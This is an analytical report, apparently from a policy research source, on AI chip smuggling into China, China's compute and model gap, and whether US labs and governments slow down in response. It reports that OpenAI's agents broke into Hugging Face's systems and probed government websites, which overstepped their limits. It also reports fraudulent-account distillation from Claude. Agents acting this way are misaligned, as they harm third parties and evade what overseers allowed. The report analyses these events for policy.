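Sellers' accounts of their own trade are not very reliable. A shop may advertise chips it cannot get, and one broker may sell to another, so adding up their sales can count the same chips twice. The best support for the general scale of diversion comes from comparing the two ends of the supply chain in the spring of 2025, when prosecutors describe $510 million of servers going to China within a few weeks and journalists found a market of over $1 billion. Some servers may be included in both figures, but Epoch AI's method allows for that by averaging the two calculations instead of adding them.

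### Why the combined estimate looks more certain

The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gave more weight to the first calculation (median 530,000), which is supported by more named cases, than to the second (median 700,000). A weighted average of those medians would be less than 615,000, but the published figure is higher because the model averages individual random draws, not medians.

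For example, suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 2, 5 or 20, so both have a median of 5. If a computer repeatedly draws one number from each and averages the two, the median of those averages is 11, because a single 20 raises a pair's average so much. Very low results also become rarer, since an average of 2 requires both draws to be 2.

The same thing happens to the lower limit of the estimate, which at 290,000 is above the lower limits of both calculations (180,000 and 230,000). A higher lower limit would be justified if the two calculations had unrelated errors, which would partly cancel out. But they draw on some of the same brokers and newspaper investigations, so they could both be wrong in the same direction.

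Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true quantity is above 300,000, but judging from the published intervals of its two separate calculations, the chance that it is lower is roughly one in five by the first and about one in ten by the second. A total in the hundreds of thousands still looks much more likely than one in the tens of thousands, because the Supermicro case alone would account for at least 70,000 H100-equivalents if prosecutors are right that most of the servers went to China.

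### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates are similar in size to Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, projected the volume for 2025. Epoch AI compares their results with its own, giving 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

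| Year and source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is much less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI used CNAS's method of multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller, along with its 2024 ranges for both. If the CNAS figure for sales per seller is too high, all three estimates are probably too high. Only Epoch AI's first calculation, which relies on indictments and a detection rate, provides a partly independent check.

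Epoch AI's total for 2024 and 2025 is 47 per cent higher than the 452,000 H100-equivalents implied by the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures. Roughly half of the difference comes from a higher estimate of the number of chips, and the rest from assuming newer models. Epoch AI assumes that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 belonged to the H100's generation, compared with about 67 per cent in the CNAS estimate, which includes more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were B200s or the similar B300s. The mix of models greatly affects the total because one B200 provides as much processing power as about eight A100s.

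All these figures end in December 2025. Epoch AI was unsure what would follow, because the United States had loosened the rules on paper and investigators had disrupted several large operations. The estimates also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Hendrix, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained at Huang's hearing that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Even the 86,000 chips that Nvidia located at Megaspeed could have served Chinese customers over a network.

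### Who has the chips

The evidence is weakest on who ends up using the chips. Epoch AI's list of cases records the people accused of moving the chips and the approximate quantities, but not the final owners. One of the few buyers it describes is a Chinese electrical appliance maker, for which a broker arranged a $120 million order. Such a company might want AI chips for its own products or be buying them for someone else.

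The Supermicro case contains hints of military users. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, and AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems. Neither connection shows that anyone used the servers for weapons, and a customer with military ties may have a large civilian business. According to Oreskovic, *The New York Times* has also reported, citing US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. Such contact is not evidence that the agency ordered the purchases or received the chips.

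There is even less evidence about frontier developers. It is disputed whether DeepSeek's early stock included smuggled H100s. In December 2025, The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that the company was developing its next model on smuggled chips from the same generation as the B200. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the story. No conviction so far is known to have linked a shipment to a particular training run.

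The total also gives little indication of how the chips are distributed among buyers. At 300 H100-equivalents per buyer, 660,000 would be spread over 2,200 buyers, none of whom could train a frontier model with those chips alone. If only a few buyers held them, the same number would make several clusters larger than the one Meta used for Llama 3.1. The orders that sellers described to reporters suggest many small buyers, while the Supermicro charges suggest that at least some customers bought far more.

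Identifying the owner would still not show what the chips were used for. A company can use the same servers to train a new model, answer customers' questions with an old one, or test a model for dangerous behaviour. The customs forms, sales contracts and inventories behind these estimates record where hardware went, or was supposed to go, but not how it was used.

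## How much capability the extra compute buys

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 and about 3 per cent of the world's, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. Smuggling could therefore matter a great deal to Chinese laboratories and still leave them far behind. How much it helps them catch up depends on whether anyone can gather enough chips for a large training run and how much a model improves with more compute.

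### Where China's compute comes from

In early 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
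| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provide a third of China's compute leaves out rented chips. If its figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents replaces ChinaTalk's lower one, smuggling accounts for 33 per cent of the compute located in China and 22 per cent of all the compute Chinese companies can use. In a companion article, ChinaTalk worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and serving customers, and also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though its analyst acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

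The domestic figure includes processors built on dies that TSMC made for Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C provide about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's counts imply that they needed 1.9 million dies. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million dies and suggests that almost all of these processors may contain TSMC dies. In that case, different forms of evasion together supplied about 40 per cent of the total.

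Counting in H100-equivalents also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because the unit is based on specified speed. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs only 60 per cent as well as an H100, while its specifications suggest about three-quarters.

### What China acquired in 2026

One forecast was that in 2026 China would acquire computing power equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or roughly 800,000 H100s. Licensed H200s would provide 60 per cent of this, Huawei's chips 25 per cent, and smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries the rest. The total now looks roughly right, but the actual mix was very different.

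| Source | Forecast for 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | About 80,000 sold from August to October, few before |
| Huawei's chips | 200,000 | About 880,000 expected for the full year |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 120,000 | Unknown |

The H200 figure comes from Nvidia's revenue. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. At about $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing held back imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that Beijing might approve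 fewer than 200,000 in total. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot supply the electricity to run them.

Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the number is too high. If Beijing did release 600,000 H200s, they would add almost as much compute as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

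Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. Huawei's production also depends partly on export-controlled parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and Chinese firms still make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use memory either stockpiled from Samsung by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and that another 80,000 use other smuggled memory. These chips account for about 40 per cent of Huawei's compute for the year. Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

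Licensing policy can change China's supply of compute far more than smugglers have, provided that Beijing lets the chips in. McGuire estimates that if Nvidia had exported three million H200s in 2026, China would have gained more compute that year than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. To avoid exaggerating the effect of the exports, McGuire assumed high Huawei output of two million chips in 2026. Split between four companies, three million H200s would have let each build a data centre nearly three times the size of the largest then operating. The exports would also have been more than four times Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling so far.

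### Rented chips

Remote access is probably the largest single source, and the least certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure comes from subtraction:

1. Chip designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2022 to 2025.
2. Without sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services, about 16 million remain.
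3. Without the chips that American frontier developers use, about 11 million remain.
4. After sorting the smaller owners into those that rent out chips and those that don't, King arrives at about 9 million.

The higher figure counts everything a Chinese customer could conceivably have rented. The lower figure counts what Chinese companies reportedly do rent, and King thinks the truth is close to it. ChinaTalk's median of about one million includes an allowance for unreported deals.

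In a single contract in December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents, or about fifty times the threshold in the November licensing rule. ChinaTalk's biggest unknown is a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. One projection from early 2026 put the two companies' largest cluster in the region at perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. That would be nearly as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggled chips.

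The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in south-east Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays, but these matter little if all the chips in a run are in the same building. A customer in Beijing then only has to send data and instructions and collect the results. For training a frontier model, a large rented cluster is probably more useful than the same number of smuggled chips spread across China, although the provider can switch it off.

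### From a stock of chips to a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a cluster achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. For 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is

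100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶.

Developers who train with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as much from the same chips.

| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1, largest version, July 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI), July 2025, as Epoch AI estimates it | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| A frontier run in December 2026, if the trend has held | 4 × 10²⁷ |

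The last row is an extrapolation, because the leading American companies do not publish how much compute they used to train their newest models. It starts from Grok 4 and applies McGuire's growth rate for frontier training runs, 4.2-fold a year since 2018. On that trend, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a near-frontier model in mid-2025, but by the end of 2026 it could supply less than a tenth of the compute for a frontier run. All 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could supply about half.

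The smuggled chips are spread across different sites, which slows training. Each chip processes part of the data, and then all the chips have to combine their results before the next step can begin. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, these results come to about 800 gigabytes. The links inside a cluster are fast enough for a step to take only a few seconds. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection, the exchange alone would take more than ten minutes, and the chips would be idle for almost all of it. Engineers can make chips exchange results less often, and research groups have trained models of around ten billion parameters across several continents this way, but frontier models are far larger.

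The owners of smuggled chips would also have to cooperate. A company with 300 smuggled H100s would need about 80 years to perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations alone, and it has little reason to lend its chips to a competitor's project. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, though it is unclear how well other engineers could maintain one.

Even China's openly built data centres are small by American standards. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that one of the largest has about 7 per cent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A single stockpile of 100,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would therefore be a major asset for a Chinese developer.

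Scattered chips can still run finished models, which takes far fewer chips working together, and this can free better-connected chips for training. Chinese officials encourage a similar split, according to AsiaOne, citing The Information: companies may buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should run their models on Chinese processors. By July 2026, Chinese chips had passed half of the home market, but Nvidia's still dominated frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Of about 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, over 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. One reason is that Nvidia's links between chips carry more than twice as much data as Huawei's newest ones.

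### How far behind Chinese models are

Using an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best public American ones. The real gap is probably larger, because the leading American companies also have stronger models they have not released.

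The gap between American and Chinese models did not widen steadily as the controls tightened. Chinese developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The United States had substantially tightened its chip rules in between. R1 is still weak evidence that the controls failed, because DeepSeek says it built R1 on a model trained with H800 chips, which were once legal to export to China. Chips bought before a rule changes keep working for years, so any effect on models is delayed.

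Loosening the controls has not provided a clean test either, because Beijing restricted imports of both the H20 and the H200. So a flat or growing gap in 2026 can't show that lawful access to American chips makes no difference.

The gap is strikingly short. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. If models improved only with the compute their developers owned, Chinese laboratories would be much further behind.

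### Better algorithms, open publication and distillation

DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, shows how much good engineering can make up for limited compute. DeepSeek trained it in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. This took roughly a twelfth of the operations Meta had used for the largest Llama 3.1 model five months earlier, and DeepSeek reported better results on most benchmarks. A large part of the reduction came from a design in which only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active at a time. By comparison, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents increase the compute located in China by about half.

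DeepSeek's total for V3 covers only the final training run. It excludes the earlier experiments that showed which designs would work, and a laboratory with more chips can test more designs. Algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on compute, and V3's efficiency may be partly due to computing that the total leaves out.

Open publication spreads such advances quickly. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a detailed description of its methods, as Meta had done for Llama. Any follower can copy published methods without acquiring more chips, but the leader can copy them too and has more chips to use them on.

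Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a more direct way to catch up. In DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, researchers tested it with an Alibaba model of 32 billion parameters. When they trained the model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, it solved 47 per cent of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition. It solved 73 per cent when they instead trained it on 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. DeepSeek owned R1, so nobody disputed its right to do this, but the experiment shows that a weaker model can gain more from a stronger model's answers than from expensive training of its own.

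American companies say that Chinese laboratories have done the same to their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within a day. In the same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to get around its access restrictions.

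These reports give the number of queries, but neither company has measured how much the other laboratories' models improved. As a rough estimate, if each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion, more than 450 times as many. Distillation on this scale cannot replace a large initial training run, but it can supply a small set of very good examples for the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. Training on those examples takes very little compute, so chip controls do little to prevent it.

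Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a laboratory needs advanced chips to distill models on a large scale and because part of the apparent success of Chinese developers comes from American models. The second argument is stronger, but it also implies that blocking fraudulent accounts might slow a follower more cheaply than intercepting servers. Gan's comparison of better laboratory security with hardware restrictions suggests something similar.

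### How many months the smuggled chips are worth

One way to express the value of extra compute is in months of progress. If the compute in a frontier run grows 4.2-fold a year, it doubles about every six months, so a developer that doubles its compute gains roughly the six months it would otherwise have spent waiting. More generally,

months gained = 12 × ln(compute with smuggled chips / compute without them) / ln(4.2).

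Applied to China as a whole, with ChinaTalk's figures for the other sources and Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the formula gives:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Counting only compute located in China | Counting rented chips too |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.6 months | 1.0 month |
| 660,000 | 3.3 months | 2.0 months |
| 1.6 million | 6.5 months | 4.3 months |

These figures rest on three assumptions: smuggled chips are as useful for training as any others, the largest Chinese training runs grow in proportion to the national stock, and all of the frontier's progress comes from compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. If that improvement also counts towards the frontier's progress, every figure in the table falls by about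 two-fifths, and the central estimate becomes one or two months.

A lower estimate is easy to defend. If most smuggled chips are in small lots, they run services for customers or companies' internal tools, and the best Chinese laboratories gain almost nothing directly. Some buyers would also have found substitutes. A company that could not get smuggled B200s might have rented them in Malaysia, so the effect of smuggling is only the compute it adds beyond what buyers would have obtained anyway.

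The strongest argument for a high estimate is that smuggled chips could be concentrated in one laboratory. A developer with 50,000 lawful H100-equivalents that obtained 100,000 smuggled ones would triple its compute. By the same formula, that is a gain of about nine months, or five after allowing for better algorithms. Such a gain could account for most of the measured gap between the two countries. The unconfirmed report that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled chips fits this scenario, but it cannot be used to calculate DeepSeek's total compute.

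Prices suggest that extra chips are valuable to their buyers. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is over $100,000 per chip, for a model that Nvidia sells for around $30,000. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its main constraint. A shortage this severe means that the controls do restrict supply, and that each chip that gets past them probably goes to someone with a pressing use for it. That use may be commercial, though, so a high price is not evidence that the buyer is training a frontier model.

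Comparing the capability gap with the amount of smuggling over time would not show how much smuggled chips help, because the controls affect both. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise in smuggling in 2025 to the ban on the H20, which reduced lawful supply and gave buyers a stronger reason to look for other chips. If Chinese models had fallen behind that year, the loss of the H20 could have hidden a benefit from smuggled chips. Better algorithms or distillation could have been the reason if they had caught up. Researchers would need to know which chips a laboratory used for a particular model, and Chinese developers now have good reason not to publish that.

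This evidence seems to best support a gain of one to three months for the country as a whole. That could matter in a close race or towards the end of a pause, but it is shorter than the remaining gap. The effect could be much larger only if one of the leading laboratories held a large share of the smuggled chips.

### Falling training costs and controls that count chips

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a task that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 35,000 after a year and 4,400 after three. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the number of chips needed after three years could be between about 700 and 17,000. Newer chips reduce that number further.

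The capability available under a fixed compute limit grows quickly. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at about 760 H100-equivalents, and a cluster just below that could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, the Commerce Department would have to lower it by roughly two-thirds every year, and before long it would be licensing the computers of universities and ordinary businesses.

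Better methods help the leader too, and it has more chips to use them on. Chip controls can therefore preserve its lead even as a follower gets more capability from a fixed stock of chips. That stock also becomes a smaller share of the world's total. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, smuggled chips that made up 3 per cent of the total at the end of 2025 would make up about 1 per cent a year later, and only slightly more if growth slowed to 2.5-fold.

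Unless smuggling grows as fast as the world's chip supply, it will therefore matter less and less to the race for the most capable model. But it could matter more for dangerous capabilities that do not require the best model, because the number of chips needed to reach them falls over time. If building a system with such a capability takes 100,000 chips this year, only someone with one of the largest clusters in China could do it in secret. Three years later, a few of the dealers' larger orders might supply enough chips.

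## Do developers and governments speed up when a rival gains

If smuggled chips advance Chinese developers by one to three months, the race becomes more dangerous only if the leaders respond by hurrying or by doing less safety work. American companies and officials have often cited competition as a reason for their decisions since January 2025. But in the second half of 2026, the two leading companies slowed parts of their work even though Chinese models were only months behind and smuggling was in the news.

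### The reaction to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model was impressive and that his company would "pull up some releases". An American developer had thus said openly that it would move faster because of a Chinese model. It is less clear what OpenAI brought forward. It released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but it had said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January. Altman also did not say that OpenAI would test its models less.

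DeepSeek gave the Trump administration a new argument for cutting federal oversight of AI, which was already its policy. Trump called DeepSeek's system a "wake-up call" and said that the United States had to be "laser-focused" on winning, according to Turkel's *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*. But he had already made the main cut on the day DeepSeek released R1, when he revoked Biden's reporting requirement for frontier training runs. The Republican platform had promised this in July 2024.

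### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. It dropped the promise in February 2026. In its new safety policy, the company argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were rushing ahead. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable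 safeguards.

Taken at face value, Anthropic's explanation is the best evidence that competition makes a leading developer less willing to stop. The narrower promise also fits the theory that a lead leaves room for caution, since it applies only if Anthropic is ahead. But the company was talking about competitors in general, and its closest ones were American. When Amodei attacked chip exports to China a month earlier, he was objecting to licensed sales, not smuggling. A company that simply found its promise too burdensome would probably have given the same explanation.

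### What the companies promised and did from August

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety, according to Fortune (2026). It also slowed work on a new model, Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that monitoring, one of OpenAI's new safeguards, adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Anthropic also paused some training, according to a September Fortune report (2026).

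In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

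Altman promised the same day to match that commitment, while Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without promising anything (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI went further on 25 September by pausing training of its most capable models, after its agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Promise or action | Position in early December |
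|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Over |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Promised outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic says the work has begun |
| 12 September | OpenAI | Promised to match this | Unclear |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | Unclear |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | A newer version was out by mid-November |
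| 30 November | Anthropic | Said it had delayed its next model from November to January | In force |

By 17 November, Epoch AI was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's best public model, so OpenAI had held back its strongest models for less than two months. That does not show when OpenAI resumed training, because it could have done much of the work on the newer version before the pause.

Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no particular incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

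Six weeks without pretraining slows a company by much less than six weeks, because its other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. If the company kept to this wait while AI takes over AI research, full automation of the research would arrive roughly two weeks later.

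### Why the companies slowed

OpenAI paused after its own agents had attacked other organisations, so it most likely did so because it had seen its safeguards fail. Political pressure is another possible reason. TechSpot points out that the August announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down.

Commercial motives could also explain much of Anthropic's caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown would have helped preserve its lead, and a reputation for caution may reassure investors. Karpf's point applies less well to the November delay, which Anthropic imposed only on itself, after its shares had begun trading.

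Rivalry among American companies also explains some of the hurrying. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep to the company's own release schedule. If the report is accurate, this is a more concrete case of a developer putting speed before safety than anything that followed DeepSeek's release.

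American antitrust law makes this rivalry harder to restrain. A week after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of illegally coordinating a slowdown.

### How much of the lead a slowdown uses

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei holds that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. In the essay where he argues this, he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On this view, if evasion shortens the American lead by a month, developers have one month less for safety work.

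The November delay is a rough test of whether that limit matters yet. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, but about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. American competitors therefore probably constrained the delay more than Chinese developers did. If smuggling had given Chinese developers one to three months, ending it would have lengthened a lead that Anthropic was mostly not using.

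Evasion would matter more if companies wanted to slow down by as much as their lead allowed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead he describes is shorter than that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States would need an agreement with China in any case. He wants American companies to pause AI research immediately, partly to show Beijing they are serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

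Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same.

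### The Trump administration's case against slowing down

The administration has used competition with China to argue against a slowdown more consistently than any of the companies. David Feith told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the administration's policy "rightly recognizes that America must win the AI race with China" (Feith, 2026). According to Lau and colleagues, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September and promised not to "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry". Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. When Trump signed the voluntary White House accord, he called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

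It is hard to tell how much of this is due to competition with China. Trump also blamed Democrats for public concern about data centres and AI, and he opposes regulation in many industries where China is not a rival. The administration has not always chosen speed, either. Its June order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, and a White House official told Axios only that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the Astra delay. There is stronger evidence that competition with China helps officials resist new safety laws than that it makes them push companies to cut existing safety work.

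### Beijing hurries to replace American chips

China's government has responded to the controls mainly by trying to do without American hardware. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security flaws and discouraged firms from buying the chip. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. The limits on H200 imports in 2026 continued that policy. In testimony to a House committee, Chan described an effort to localise nearly every major segment of the chip supply chain "in the face of U.S.-led export controls". But Anthropic points out in *2028* that Beijing launched its main chip industry programmes years before the controls.

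This policy slows Chinese developers' progress. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

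These speakers may have wanted to persuade Beijing to approve more imports, but the high prices that Chinese buyers pay are consistent with their complaints. Chinese laboratories have also put effort into efficiency, which Chan attributes to export controls, weaker domestic chips and a lack of capital.

The Chinese government is therefore hurrying to build a chip industry, which somewhat weakens China's best AI models in the short run. Hurrying to build chips is different from cutting safety work to catch up. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, but this does not show that they tested less because of the race.

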